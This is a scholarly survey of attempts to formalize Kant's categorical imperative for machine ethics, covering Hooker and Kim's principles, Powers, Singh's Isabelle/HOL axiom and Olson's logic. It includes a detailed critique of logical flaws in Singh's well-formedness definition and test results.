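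The principle permits some lies. Hooker and Kim take the case of office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank and her family were. The workers lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with that reason lied, the police might stop believing such denials, but they still wouldn't learn where anyone was hiding, so the lie is generalizable. This is the right answer, but it depends on how one describes the purpose. Suppose the workers lied so that the police would leave without searching the building. If the police never believed denials, they would search anyway, and the lie would not be generalizable. One description may be closer to what the workers had in mind, but it would be strange if the lie were wrong under the second.

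The quiet side road raises the opposite problem. "I want a quiet drive and this road is quiet, so I will take it" has the same structure as the plan to steal the watch. If every driver who wanted a quiet drive took that road, it would stop being quiet, so the driver acts wrongly by the reasoning Hooker and Kim apply to the theft. Adding "if not too many others are taking it" would make the driver's plan permissible, but then the thief could add "if not too many others are stealing".

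The principle also permits some plans that Kant condemned. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, observes that the principle rules out only plans that involve a contradiction in conception. A plan to ignore people in need passes, because a world in which everyone ignores them is unpleasant but possible, and the reasons for ignoring them ("helping is a nuisance") would still hold there. Hooker and Kim have no counterpart to Kant's second test, the contradiction in the will, so they have to use the utilitarian principle to rule out this selfish plan.

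### Joint autonomy

The second principle protects other people's action plans. The simple version, in Hooker's preprint, makes it unethical to choose a plan that one is rationally constrained to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan. Murder violates it most completely, because a dead person can't carry out any plans. But someone who throws a bomb into a crowd may not know who will be hurt, and so may not be rationally constrained to believe that the bomb will ruin any particular person's plans. Hooker and Kim therefore compare the agent's plan with the plans of a group. The group's plans must be compatible with each other, since otherwise some would fail whatever the agent did.

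To say that one act interferes with another, they write A(a) ↪ ¬A′(b). They use a special arrow because interference has a direction. If I pull someone off the road, I interfere with that person's crossing, but Hooker and Kim don't want to say that the person's crossing interferes with my pulling. They leave the notion of interference unanalysed and assume that it is clear enough in practice. Agent a violates the joint autonomy of agents b₁, …, bₙ when

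□P(C(a) ∧ C₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(bₙ)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬(A₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(bₙ)))

So the agent must be unable to deny two things: that everyone's reasons could apply at the same time, and that the act would stop the others from all carrying out their plans.

Hooker and Kim derive the principle from the idea that an agent chooses for everyone. Rules for all agents are rational only if everyone can follow them together, and an agent whose plan interferes with other people's plans makes the rules incompatible. In a preprint, Hooker also argues that if I interfere with someone for certain reasons, that person could have the same reasons for interfering with me, so I am endorsing interference with my own plans and deciding not to do what I decide to do. Neither argument is quite convincing, because a chess player can try to thwart her opponent's plan, and endorse her opponent's attempt to do the same, without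 deciding to lose.

The conditional form of action plans does most of the work in Hooker and Kim's best example. A pedestrian wants to reach a bus stop across the street and plans to cross if no dangerous traffic is coming:

wants the bus stop ∧ ¬car coming ⇒ cross

If a bystander grabs the pedestrian's arm when the road is clear, both sets of reasons apply together and the grab stops the crossing, so it violates autonomy. Now suppose a car is coming, and the pedestrian hasn't noticed it and doesn't hear the bystander shout. The bystander's plan is "if a car is coming and the pedestrian is crossing, pull the pedestrian back". Combining the reasons gives "a car is coming and no car is coming", which is impossible. The first condition for a violation is not met, so the rescue respects autonomy even though it uses force.

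On this account, the rescue is acceptable because the pedestrian never planned to walk in front of a car. The explanation is attractive, but it requires the plan to mention the traffic itself. If the plan was "cross if I see no car coming", the reasons are compatible after all, because a car could be coming that the pedestrian doesn't see. The rescue would then count as a violation. The pedestrian would be equally grateful under either plan, and probably couldn't say which one they had.

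McDonald offers a counterexample in which two guests at a party each plan to eat the last slice of brie, and one takes it first. This thwarts the other's plan, but the first guest has done nothing wrong. Hooker and Kim could answer that the other guest planned to eat the slice only if it was still there, which seems a fair description of how people behave at parties. But a murderer could likewise claim that the victim planned to go to work only if nobody killed him first. Hooker and Kim would then have to explain why "if it is still there" belongs in a plan and "if nobody kills me" doesn't. The rule of maximal generality doesn't obviously help, since neither condition is much of a reason for acting.

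Hooker and Kim hold that preventing unethical behaviour doesn't violate autonomy, because unethical behaviour has no coherent rationale and so isn't action. This relies on the doubtful claim that a thief doesn't act. The interference must also be minimal. In Hooker's examples, one may grab a mugger's arm but may not tie someone up to stop them filing a false tax return, because that would prevent many innocent acts as well. The principle thus protects only ethical plans, and the definition looks circular because a plan is ethical only if it respects other people's autonomy.

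### The patient's medicine, with and without consent

In the Andersons' reminder case, Hooker and Kim deny that the machine violates the patient's autonomy by telling the overseer about a refused dose, because the patient's wish to keep the refusal secret is a preference and not an action plan. The patient might plan not to tell the overseer personally, but the machine doesn't interfere with that plan.

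To make the case harder, they suppose that patients who refuse their medicine lose certain privileges. Use these abbreviations:

- G: the patient has given informed consent to notification.
- M: the patient takes the medicine on time.
- W: the patient wants to use the privileges.
- N: the machine notifies the overseer.
- U: the patient uses the privileges.

If the machine requires consent, its rule is G ∧ ¬M ⇒ N. A patient who knows the rule can have two relevant plans. One is to take the medicine and use the privileges, M ∧ W ⇒ U. The other is to use the privileges without having taken the medicine if there was no consent, ¬G ∧ ¬M ∧ W ⇒ U. The machine's reasons are G and ¬M, so they can't apply together with the first plan's reasons, which include M, or the second's, which include ¬G. The rule therefore respects autonomy.

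Without the consent condition, the rule is ¬M ⇒ N. Its reason is compatible with ¬G ∧ ¬M ∧ W, and notifying the staff leads to the loss of the privileges, so the rule is unethical if any patient has the second plan. Hooker and Kim's later version involves something more serious than privileges. The medicine keeps a patient from becoming disoriented, the nursing home confines disoriented patients to the building for their safety, and the patient plans to go out anyway. The machine may notify the staff if she agreed to this policy when she voluntarily moved in.

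This is more precise than a single autonomy score because it identifies which of the patient's plans the machine would frustrate. But the formula records only that the patient consented at some time. A patient who signed on admission and has since changed her mind might plan to go out regardless. Hooker and Kim exclude that plan by stipulating that a rational plan must take the earlier consent into account. Their requirements for consent (the patient must understand the consequences and have realistic alternatives) apply to the moment of signing. A programmer could add a condition that the patient has not withdrawn consent, but would need a reason that the principle doesn't supply.

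McDonald raises a problem about consent with an imaginary car whose buyers agree that the doors will stay locked unless they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. Everyone could sign such a contract, and the drivers consented, yet a driver stuck in the car seems to have lost her autonomy. Hooker and Kim could reply that giving the consent must itself be a coherent action plan. But their formal definition compares an agent's plan only with the plans of other agents, so it doesn't cover the case where someone signs away her own future choices.

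### Maximizing utility among the plans that are left

The third principle is utilitarian. Let u(A(a), C(a)) be the total net expected utility of act A under conditions C. To pass, a plan with reasons C and act A has to meet this condition:

◇∀A′(u(A(a), C(a)) ≥ u(A′(a), C(a)))

Here A′ is any act that is available in the same circumstances and passes the other two principles. In words, the agent can rationally believe that no permissible alternative would do more good. The quantifier ranges over acts, which are predicates, so the formula belongs to second-order logic. The other formulas quantify only over agents.

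Sending the manager to prison by false testimony would interfere with nearly everything she plans to do, so the restriction on A′ excludes it before anyone adds up the gains to the ten thousand shareholders.

They defend the principle by appealing to the universality of reason again. Anyone who acts must regard something as valuable for its own sake, such as happiness. If happiness is a reason for me to act, it can't matter whose reason it is, so I must value other people's happiness too. Hooker adds that part of valuing happiness is doing what one can to promote it. This argument supports caring about others, but it doesn't explain why one should add up everyone's utility. Kim and colleagues concede in a footnote that one might instead improve the position of the worst-off person, as John Rawls proposed, or combine utility with equality. They use the simple sum because it is easier to explain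 and close enough for many practical purposes, but a machine that has to divide scarce medicine must be given the right rule.

Utility also depends on local expectations. In some places drivers pull out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers allow for it. Elsewhere the same manoeuvre is dangerous because nobody expects it. So a self-driving car could rightly wait in one city and pull out in another. The local customs affect only the consequences of pulling out and do not themselves determine what is ethical.

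The principle remains very demanding. McDonald imagines telling a self-driving car to go to the shop for some brie and being told about other things one could do that would benefit society more. The formula has this awkward result because it always requires the best permissible act, and buying cheese is rarely the best.

### Test propositions

In 2018 Hooker and Kim wrote that a plan is generalizable *only if* the formula is true. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, changed this to "if and only if", and Kim and colleagues kept the change in their 2021 revision of that paper. Under the old wording, a false formula was enough to reject a plan, but a true one didn't show that the plan was generalizable. Under the new wording it does, though it still doesn't show that the plan is ethical. The utilitarian formula remains an "only if", and Kim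 and colleagues describe all three principles as necessary conditions that may not be the only ones, so a programmer can use them to show that a rule is wrong but not to prove that it is right.

The larger change is in what one does with the formulas. Inserting a particular action plan into a principle produces what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition, which must be true if the plan is to pass. For an ambulance that uses its siren whenever this gets it to its destination sooner, the test proposition is

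◇P(∀x(sooner with siren(x) ⇒ use siren(x)) ∧ sooner with siren(a) ∧ use siren(a))

Ethical principles determine which proposition to test, and observation determines whether it is true. For example, one might find out whether motorists would ignore sirens if ambulances used them on every trip, or ask shop owners what they would do if theft became widespread. Machine learning can help establish such facts but contributes no moral principles, which is how Kim and colleagues hope to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". They think a program could generate test propositions automatically, though less easily for the utilitarian principle. The part of the system that makes ethical decisions has to consist of explicit rules, since otherwise there are no action plans to test.

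Ethics and fact aren't quite as separate as this suggests. A survey can show how shop owners expect to react, but the test proposition is about what the agent can rationally believe, and rationality is a standard that beliefs can fail to meet. The standard isn't a moral one, so it brings in no moral intuition, but somebody has to apply it. McDonald doubted in 2022 that machines could, because they would need a conception of rational belief and enough imagination to picture a world where everyone acts on the same plan. Language models can now describe fairly sensibly what shops would do about universal theft, so the need for imagination looks less daunting than it did. How a machine should decide which of its beliefs it is irrational to deny is a harder question, and Kim and colleagues don't give a procedure.

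Kim and colleagues also simplify the autonomy principle. Agent a's plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) is consistent with b's plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b) when

◇P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

So a plan passes if the agent can rationally believe either that both acts could happen or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. The pedestrian rescue still passes on the second ground. The 2018 formula had an arrow for interference, which distinguished the bystander's grabbing from the pedestrian's crossing. The new formula has no such arrow, and if the grabbing is inconsistent with the crossing, then the crossing is also inconsistent with the grabbing. On a clear road, each person therefore violates the other's autonomy, unless one has already classed the bystander's plan as unethical.

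### Braking for a pedestrian

The last example in the 2021 paper involves a real conflict. A pedestrian dashes in front of a moving car. The driver can avoid hitting the pedestrian by slamming on the brake, but another car is following closely, and a sudden stop could cause a crash. The driver has two possible plans with the same reasons, braking immediately or not braking immediately.

Kim and colleagues first compare braking with whatever the driver behind has planned, say driving home. The first half of the test proposition is

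◇P(a brakes ∧ the driver behind drives home)

They count this as true, because it is possible that the cars won't collide, even if that is improbable. Braking therefore respects autonomy. Next they compare not braking with whatever the pedestrian has planned, say walking to work:

◇P(a doesn't brake ∧ the pedestrian walks to work)

They count this as false, and the pedestrian's reasons are clearly compatible with the driver's, so not braking violates autonomy. The driver should brake. They see no need to check the other principles, since only one of the plans is left. (This assumes that some plan always passes all three.)

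Most people would agree that the driver should brake, but the argument uses two standards. Kim and colleagues explain in the 2019 version that braking doesn't necessarily cause an accident, whereas failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. That harm isn't certain, because the pedestrian might leap clear or the driver might swerve. If the mere physical possibility of avoiding harm is enough to permit braking, it is also enough to permit not braking.

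A small change in the odds can turn a prohibited action into the recommended one. Suppose that a minibus with ten people is close behind, that braking is 99% likely to kill them all, and that not braking is certain to kill the pedestrian. The autonomy principle then requires the driver to brake, because the minibus might stop in time. But if the pedestrian has a 1% chance of leaping clear, both plans satisfy the autonomy principle, so the utilitarian principle applies, and it favours not braking.

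If P is read more strictly, as "there is a fair chance that", not braking fails, as it should. But braking also fails whenever a crash is likely, which leaves the driver with no permissible option. Kim and colleagues reject the plan to steal the watch because shops would respond to universal theft with better security. But it is physically possible that one shop couldn't afford cameras and that the thief got away, so the theft fails only on the stricter reading.

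| Plan | Kim and colleagues' verdict | If P means "barely possible" | If P means "a fair chance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the watch | fails | passes | fails |
| Brake, with a crash likely | passes | passes | fails |
| Don't brake | fails | passes | fails |

Neither reading gives all three verdicts. A stricter reading of ◇, on which the driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape, doesn't help, because the formula only requires the driver to believe that escape is *possible*, which is rational. Deleting P would make the formula about what the driver can believe will happen, but then braking may again fail the test when a crash is likely.

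The autonomy principle probably needs a way to handle risk, such as comparing how likely each plan is to ruin someone else's plan. This comparison would give the right answer in the original case, where braking might cause a crash and not braking would almost certainly kill someone. But it would also introduce weights and thresholds that nobody has derived from the coherence of reasons.

A formal semantics would at least have required choosing between the readings, because it would specify when P(p) is true. Kim and colleagues state that they define neither a deductive system nor a formal semantics, because their project doesn't need them. They borrow the notation to make the principles more precise, and the only law they give for the operators is that ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p. A reader can follow the examples by supplying the intended meaning of P each time, but a theorem prover can't, and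 it would have no rules for deriving a verdict on the driver from the formulas.

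## The universal law test in a theorem prover: Kroy, Powers and Singh

Kant's formula has also attracted people who do want a formal semantics. In 1976 the philosopher Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of the categorical imperative in the journal *Kant-Studien*, using deontic logic. Singh, who later put Kroy's version of the universal law on a computer, reports its central idea: if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone. With P for "permitted", one can write this as

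∃x P A(x) → ∀x P A(x)

The rule captures the unfairness of making an exception for oneself. A borrower who claims a right to break promises while denying it to others violates the rule, but one who is happy for everyone to break promises does not. The rule only compares what people may do. It doesn't represent the universalized world, in which everyone does it, so it can't determine whether the false promise is permissible until someone supplies a verdict for at least one person. Acts must also be described at the right level. The owner of a house may sell it and a stranger may not, so the act has to be "selling one's own house" rather than "selling this house".

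### Powers on what a consistency test would need

The philosopher Thomas Powers brought the universal law to machine ethics in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), which suggests that a machine could test the maxim of each action it considers for consistency and class the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The usual way to get three categories from one test is to run it twice. If the maxim of doing the act fails, the act is forbidden; if the maxim of not doing it fails, the act is obligatory; if neither fails, the act is merely permissible.

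Powers worries that such a test might be vacuous, forbidding only obviously contradictory maxims. It would reject "I will keep my promise and break it" but accept "I will promise falsely in order to get money", which contains no contradiction until someone adds that people stop believing promises that borrowers always break. Powers therefore considers giving the machine a set of subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. The choice of these rules matters greatly to anyone who hopes to do without moral intuitions. A rule about when people stop trusting each other is a background fact, but a rule that people are entitled to the truth would already assume that false promises are wrong.

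The machine may also have to allow exceptions. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so a machine that has deduced "keep the lunch appointment" must keep that conclusion even after it finds an injured cyclist on the way. In a non-monotonic logic, new information can defeat an earlier conclusion. Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, considers three views of how the categorical imperative works. Only the simplest, mere consistency, has the machine deduce actions directly from the facts.

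On another view, the machine reasons as people do in everyday life. Dyoub and colleagues explain that this version would use the default logic of the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. Under a default rule, if A holds and B is consistent with everything else you know, you conclude C. The machine could then conclude that it should keep the appointment as long as nothing it knows counts against doing so. The logic lets the machine withdraw that conclusion once it knows that an injured cyclist counts against going to lunch, but someone has to give it that knowledge.

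On the remaining view, which Powers calls coherency, the machine builds up a system of maxims and revises it roughly as people revise their beliefs. Dyoub and colleagues find it unclear how a machine would add a new maxim to such a system. A consistency check can show that two maxims clash, but not which one to give up. If the machine keeps whichever it adopted first, its ethics will depend on the order in which it learned its maxims.

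Powers did not expect the machine to be a moral agent in the full sense. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, he argues that it need only produce a simulacrum of ethical deliberation, and adds that a great many humans may do no better. Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, complain that he gives no details of a formalization, and conclude that formalizing Kant's first formula in effect remained an open problem. Olson (2026) repeats their judgement but names one exception, Singh's system.

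### Singh's definitions

Singh built the system for a Harvard bachelor's thesis in 2022 and described it in a paper the same year. It uses a dyadic deontic logic by the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones. Each model of this logic specifies directly which propositions are obligatory in which contexts, instead of ranking worlds from better to worse. The models must meet certain conditions, such as that nothing impossible is obligatory. Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues had already built this logic in Isabelle/HOL, and Singh added about a hundred lines, including the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom.

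Singh follows Onora O'Neill in treating a maxim as a triple of circumstances, act and goal, written (C, A, G). For the false promise, C is being short of cash, A is promising a repayment that one doesn't intend to make, and G is getting money easily. (Olson leaves the circumstances out, because an agent can tailor them until a bad maxim passes.) C and G are propositions, true or false at each world. A is an open sentence, which becomes a proposition once one says who is acting. For a maxim M = (C, A, G) and an agent s, Singh defines the remaining terms like this:

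- s wills M if C → A(s) holds at every world. Whenever the circumstances obtain, s does the act.
- M is effective for s if, at every world, s wills M if and only if G is true.
- M is not universalizable for s if, at every world, "everyone wills M" implies "M is not effective for s".
- M is well-formed for s at a world if ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)) is true there.

The axiom then covers every maxim M and every agent s. If M is well-formed for s at every world, and M is not universalizable for s, then M is prohibited for s at every world.

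This is meant to be Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant. Effectiveness is defined more strictly than in everyday use, since it also requires that the goal not come about when s doesn't will the maxim. Hooker and Kim's C(x), in the previous section, allows some people to be in the relevant circumstances and others not, but Singh's C doesn't vary from person to person. If it is true at a world, universalizing the maxim makes everyone there do the act. To model the false promise, one has to pretend that everyone is short of money, or read "everyone" as "everyone who is short of money".

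The requirement that maxims be well-formed has no precedent in the literature on Kant. Singh discovered while working in Isabelle that the axiom is inconsistent without it, and considers this a small philosophical finding. The requirement is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh's example of a badly formed maxim is to eat breakfast, when eating breakfast, in order to eat breakfast.

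A contradiction might arise, for example, if we keep that circumstance and that act but choose a goal that breakfast never achieves, such as flying. Everyone trivially follows the maxim and nobody flies, so under the unrestricted axiom, a person who is eating breakfast is obligated not to be eating breakfast. Carmo and Jones's logic excludes this obligation because it is impossible to fulfill.

Singh also used the countermodel finder Nitpick. It found a model of the original logic in which the Formula of Universal Law is false, so the original logic doesn't already imply the formula. After Singh added the formula as an axiom, Nitpick found a model that satisfies all the axioms, so the enlarged logic is consistent.

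### The lie, the joke and the murderer at the door

Singh applies the system to two old disputes about Kant and lying. Critics say that Kant's ban on lies must cover jokes, since someone who tells a tall story for fun also says what isn't true. Korsgaard answers that a lie, unlike a joke, needs to deceive somebody.

To prove that lying is prohibited, Singh assumes that the maxim is well-formed for everyone at every world and that its circumstances hold at every world. A maxim counts as a lie if the act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and the goal requires that someone believe it. The last assumption, which Singh calls the convention of trust, is that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. So if everyone tells the lie, nobody believes it and the liar's goal is not achieved. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

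For the joke, Singh keeps the set-up and the convention of trust and changes only the goal, which no longer requires anyone to believe the falsehood. Isabelle accepts a proof that the joke is permissible.

The other dispute concerns a murderer, Bill, who knocks on the door and asks for Sara, his intended victim. Sara is at home. May you say that she is out? Critics argue that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing what they heard at the door and would search the house anyway, so the lie would fail the test. Korsgaard replies that Bill can't announce what he is planning. He has to suppose that you don't know who he is, so he has no reason to expect a lie, even in a world where everyone lies to murderers. In effect, you are lying to a liar. (If the murderer does announce his intentions, Korsgaard concedes that the argument no longer works, and thinks you should refuse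 to answer.)

Singh turns this into three assumptions about belief:

- Protecting Sara requires that Bill believe she is not at home.
- If one person thinks that another is uttering a sentence as a falsehood, the first person doesn't believe the sentence.
- If everyone acts on a maxim, then anyone who believes that another person takes the circumstances to hold will expect that person to do the act.

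Singh calls the last of these the heaviest of the three. Together they are supposed to mean that Bill has no reason to think you are lying, because he doesn't think you know there is a murderer at the door and so doesn't expect you to act on the maxim about murderers. Isabelle again accepts a proof that the lie is permissible.

### Eight tests

To go beyond a few worked cases, Singh wrote eight tests based on the philosophical literature and moral intuition. Each test is a sentence in the logic that a faithful version of Kant's ethics should satisfy, and Isabelle searches for a proof or a countermodel. Singh ran the tests on the new system, on Carmo and Jones's logic alone, and on Kroy's rule.

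| Test | Bare logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universal law is stronger than the base logic | fails | passes | passes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | fails | passes | passes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | fails | fails | passes |
| "Obliged to do A and B" means the same as "obliged to do A and obliged to do B" | fails | fails | passes |
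| Acts that not everyone can do are prohibited | fails | fails | passes |
| The system represents maxims, not just acts | fails | fails | passes |
| The system can prohibit acts that depend on conventions, such as false promising | fails | fails | passes |
| The system can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | fails | fails | passes |

Kroy's rule is about treating people alike, so its two passes are expected. It fails the tests in the last two rows because a rule that only compares permissions can't prohibit an act on its own.

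The perfect score for Singh's system is less impressive than it looks, because Singh checked the system against the tests while building it, as in test-driven development. The row about maxims also concerns what one can type into the system, and Kroy's rule was bound to fail it. More importantly, none of the eight tests involves a harmless act that the system should permit, so a system that prohibited everything could do well on several of them.

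### What "well-formed" means as printed

On a literal reading of the published definitions, Singh's system comes close to doing that. In ordinary logic, C → G is false only when C is true and G is false. So ¬(C → G) means that the circumstances hold and the goal is not achieved, and ¬(C → A(s)) means that the circumstances hold and s doesn't do the act. The axiom applies to maxims that are well-formed at *every* world, so it applies only when, at every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is not achieved and s doesn't do the act.

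Take a maxim that nobody would object to: "when it rains, I will carry an umbrella, to keep dry". Suppose it is well-formed for me at every world in Singh's sense. The steps are short:

1. At every world it is raining, I carry no umbrella, and I get wet.
2. So C → A(me) is false at every world, and I never will the maxim.
3. So "everyone wills the maxim" is false at every world, because I am one of the people it covers.
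4. A conditional with a false first half is true. So "if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" is true at every world, and the maxim counts as not universalizable.
5. The axiom therefore prohibits me from carrying an umbrella in the rain.

These steps don't depend on the umbrella example, so on this reading the axiom prohibits every maxim it applies to. It applies only to maxims that the agent doesn't act on at any possible world. If I carry the umbrella at even one world, the maxim is not well-formed at that world, and the axiom doesn't apply to it. The same is true of the false promise.

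Singh's source files might define well-formedness differently from the paper, but the printed proofs fit the literal reading. Singh says one advantage of Isabelle is that it can list the facts each proof used. The proof that the lie is not universalizable uses only the fact that the maxim is a triple of the right kind and the assumption that it is well-formed. An earlier step also uses the assumption that the circumstances hold everywhere. No step uses the definition of a lie or the convention of trust, so one could delete both, replace the lie with a truthful answer, and prove that truthful answers are prohibited.

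The countermodel that Nitpick found before Singh added the axiom also fits. It has one person and one world, where the maxim's circumstances hold, but the person doesn't do the act and the goal isn't achieved.

The permissibility proofs have a more serious problem. Singh assumes that the joke is well-formed for everyone at every world. On the literal reading, the axiom then prohibits the joke, yet Singh proves that it is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it does in standard deontic logic, the assumptions behind the proof contradict the axiom. Isabelle correctly accepts the proof, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, but the proof doesn't apply to any joke that someone could tell.

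The joke proof doesn't cite the axiom, and it is hard to see how the axiom could have helped, since it only gives conditions for prohibiting maxims, not for permitting them. The proof cites only the form of the maxim, its well-formedness and the definition of a joke. Singh prints that definition in words, saying that the goal doesn't require that someone believe the falsehood. If the code expresses "doesn't require" by negating a conditional, there has to be a world where the goal is achieved and nobody believes the story. But well-formedness makes the goal fail at every world. The definition of a joke would then contradict well-formedness, which would explain how Isabelle reached its conclusion without the axiom.

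The proof about the murderer has the same conflict with the axiom, because Singh assumes that your maxim is well-formed at every world. It cites only two assumptions, that the *murderer's* maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door at every world. Singh notes in the listing that the proof doesn't use the three assumptions about belief because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. But failing to derive a prohibition doesn't establish a permission. The formal result doesn't use Korsgaard's argument about what Bill expects to hear.

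Several of the test results also need to be reinterpreted. A system that prohibits every maxim within its scope will prohibit false promising and killing, so passing those tests doesn't show that it can tell a wrong act from an innocent one. The same is true of the result for acts that not everyone can do. The representation of maxims is unaffected, since it concerns the input. The results about obligations may also stand, but they concern the logic of "ought" and don't show that the system can tell lies from jokes.

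Singh's consistency check could not have caught the problem. Nitpick showed that the logic and the axiom have a model together, but the axiom can prohibit every well-formed maxim in that model. The contradiction appears only when one adds the assumptions of a particular permissibility proof. It would have been worth using Nitpick to look for a model in which all the joke's assumptions hold.

### Repairing the definition

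Singh's verbal explanation of well-formedness, that the circumstances don't already contain the goal and the act, is sensible and suggests a natural repair. The formal condition should be that the circumstances *entail* neither of them. This requires only one world where C holds without G, and one (perhaps a different one) where C holds without A(s). The breakfast maxim is still excluded, because in every world, someone who is eating breakfast is eating breakfast.

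Here is the false promise in a small model. The borrower s needs money at all three worlds, and so does everyone else.

| World | s promises falsely | Everyone else promises falsely | s gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | no | yes |
| w2 | yes | yes | no |
| w3 | no | no | no |

The printed definition excludes this maxim because s makes the promise at w1 and w2. The repaired definition allows it because the circumstances hold at w2 without the goal and at w3 without the act. w2 is the only world where everyone follows the maxim, and s doesn't get the money there. So the maxim is not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it for the reason Kant gave. The argument about lying works the same way and now depends on the convention of trust.

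The repair works only if willing and effectiveness are judged one world at a time. On Singh's printed definition, willing a maxim means following it at every world. Because s declined to promise at w3, s would not count as willing the maxim at w2, and the old problem would return. The Isabelle listings seem to evaluate willing world by world, so the problem may lie only in how the paper states the definition.

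A harder problem is that the repaired axiom prohibits maxims that are futile but not immoral. It prohibits "When it rains, I will carry an umbrella, to become a millionaire" because the maxim isn't effective when everyone acts on it, but it isn't effective when one person acts on it either. Korsgaard's contradiction arises when universal practice defeats a purpose that the act would otherwise have served, and the definitions need a condition to capture that. The condition could require a world like w1, where s does the act and gets what s wants.

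The axiom may also prohibit too much. Carmo and Jones's operator takes an act and a context, with no separate argument for a purpose. A lie and a joke can consist of the same words spoken in the same circumstances, so if "prohibited" means that s ought not to do A in circumstances C, prohibiting the lie also prohibits the joke. Singh rightly insists that Kant judges maxims and not bare acts, but then the goal has to appear in the verdict as well as in the test.

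Even after these changes, the axiom could not be used to prove that anything is permissible. Changing it to an "if and only if" would make a well-formed maxim permissible whenever it is universalizable. The joke would then be permissible, given the further fact that people can still enjoy tall stories in a world where everyone tells them. But the policy of the prosperous man who never helps anyone would also be permissible, since he could still achieve his purpose if everyone adopted it. Kant condemns that policy with his second test, the contradiction in the will, which Singh's axiom does not include.

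People would still have to describe what an agent is doing. Singh imagines an "ethics engine" with a parser that turns real situations into maxims. For a drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory, the parser would have to produce a maxim about bombing a factory beside a hospital, in wartime, to end the war quickly, so the choice to mention the hospital would be made before any proof begins.

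### Diekmann's outcome-based version

Diekmann (2023) also works in Isabelle but reads Kant very differently. *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie* uses the categorical imperative to teach German readers how to build models in Isabelle. Diekmann treats actions "extensionally", which means that two actions with the same externally measurable results are the same action. He admits that this probably conflicts sharply with Kant, for whom the good will behind an action is what matters. A lie and a joke with the same measurable results could not differ morally under this approach, so it loses the distinction that Singh wanted to capture.

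In exchange, his model is easier to write in Isabelle's own logic. He uses one general definition of the imperative to derive, for toy worlds, that stealing is bad, that creating something valuable is good, that property may change hands only by consent, and that a tax system should treat everyone alike. He says none of this is new or surprising, and calls the document an unstable snapshot containing many personal opinions.

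Diekmann explains that the software checks every proof with a core of about 2,500 lines of code, even if a much larger program found the proof. He therefore leaves the proofs out of the printed version and asks readers to concentrate on the definitions and on what the theorems mean. He also has a section on trivial maxims that always satisfy his imperative. A search for maxims that always *fail* would have been a useful addition to Singh's eight tests.

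## The universal law test in a logic of willing and causing: Olson

Singh's definition of effectiveness compares where the agent wills the maxim with where the goal is true, so it can't express that the act *brings about* the goal. In April 2026 Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, posted a logic that can, called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). In FULL, a practical contradiction is supposed to follow from what it is to will something rationally, once the agent knows enough ordinary facts. Olson does not define effectiveness.

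The idea comes from Kant by way of Korsgaard. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power. Korsgaard explains that willing something, unlike wishing for it, involves regarding yourself as its cause. A false promiser who universalizes his maxim therefore wills the removal of the causal connection he relies on.

### The operators and their rules

Olson's example is Karli, who wants to travel but has no money. She thinks of getting it from her friend Jan by promising a repayment that she doesn't intend to make. The logic has four main operators:

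- Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)): Karli makes Jan a false promise. With ¬ in front, she omits to.
- Causes(φ, ψ): the act or omission φ causes ψ.
- Wills(karli, φ): Karli wills that φ be true.
- For(φ, ψ): the agent does φ in order to achieve ψ.

A maxim is a formula of the last kind. If F stands for Karli's false promise to Jan and T for Karli's having travel money, her maxim M is For(F, T). Six rules govern the operators:

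- R1: from Causes(φ, ψ), infer φ → ψ.
- R2: from Wills(a, φ), infer ¬Wills(a, ¬φ).
- R3: from φ → ψ, infer Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ).
- R4: willing anything at all requires certain facts. Olson uses only one, Wills(a, φ) → Alive(a).
- R5: from For(φ, ψ), infer φ, and infer that the agent wills ψ.
- R6: from For(φ, ψ), infer Causes(φ, ψ).

R2 and R3 describe an ideally rational agent, since real people sometimes will incompatible things and overlook what their aims involve. R6 is meant to capture Kant's point about ends and means, but it is stronger. Together with R5 and R1, it guarantees that anyone who acts on a maxim achieves its purpose. It would follow that a surgeon who operated to save a patient never acted on that maxim if the patient died. Olson explains the rule with a weaker claim, that a rational agent must *take* the act to be a cause. A rule leading from Wills(a, For(φ, ψ)) to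 Wills(a, Causes(φ, ψ)) would express this better, and Olson's proofs would still work.

To universalize a maxim, Olson replaces names with variables. The agent and everyone or everything named in the purpose get "for every", and names that occur only in the act get "there is some". Karli's maxim becomes

UL(M): ∀x(Wills(x, x has travel money) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. "Somebody" replaces Jan because imagining everyone lying to Jan would be pointless.

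A maxim M is permissible for agent a exactly when no contradiction follows from the background facts together with Wills(a, UL(M)) and Wills(a, M). Otherwise, it is impermissible. For(φ, ψ) is obligatory when For(¬φ, ψ) is impermissible. Each verdict applies to the whole maxim, including its purpose, so a lie and a joke in the same words can get different verdicts.

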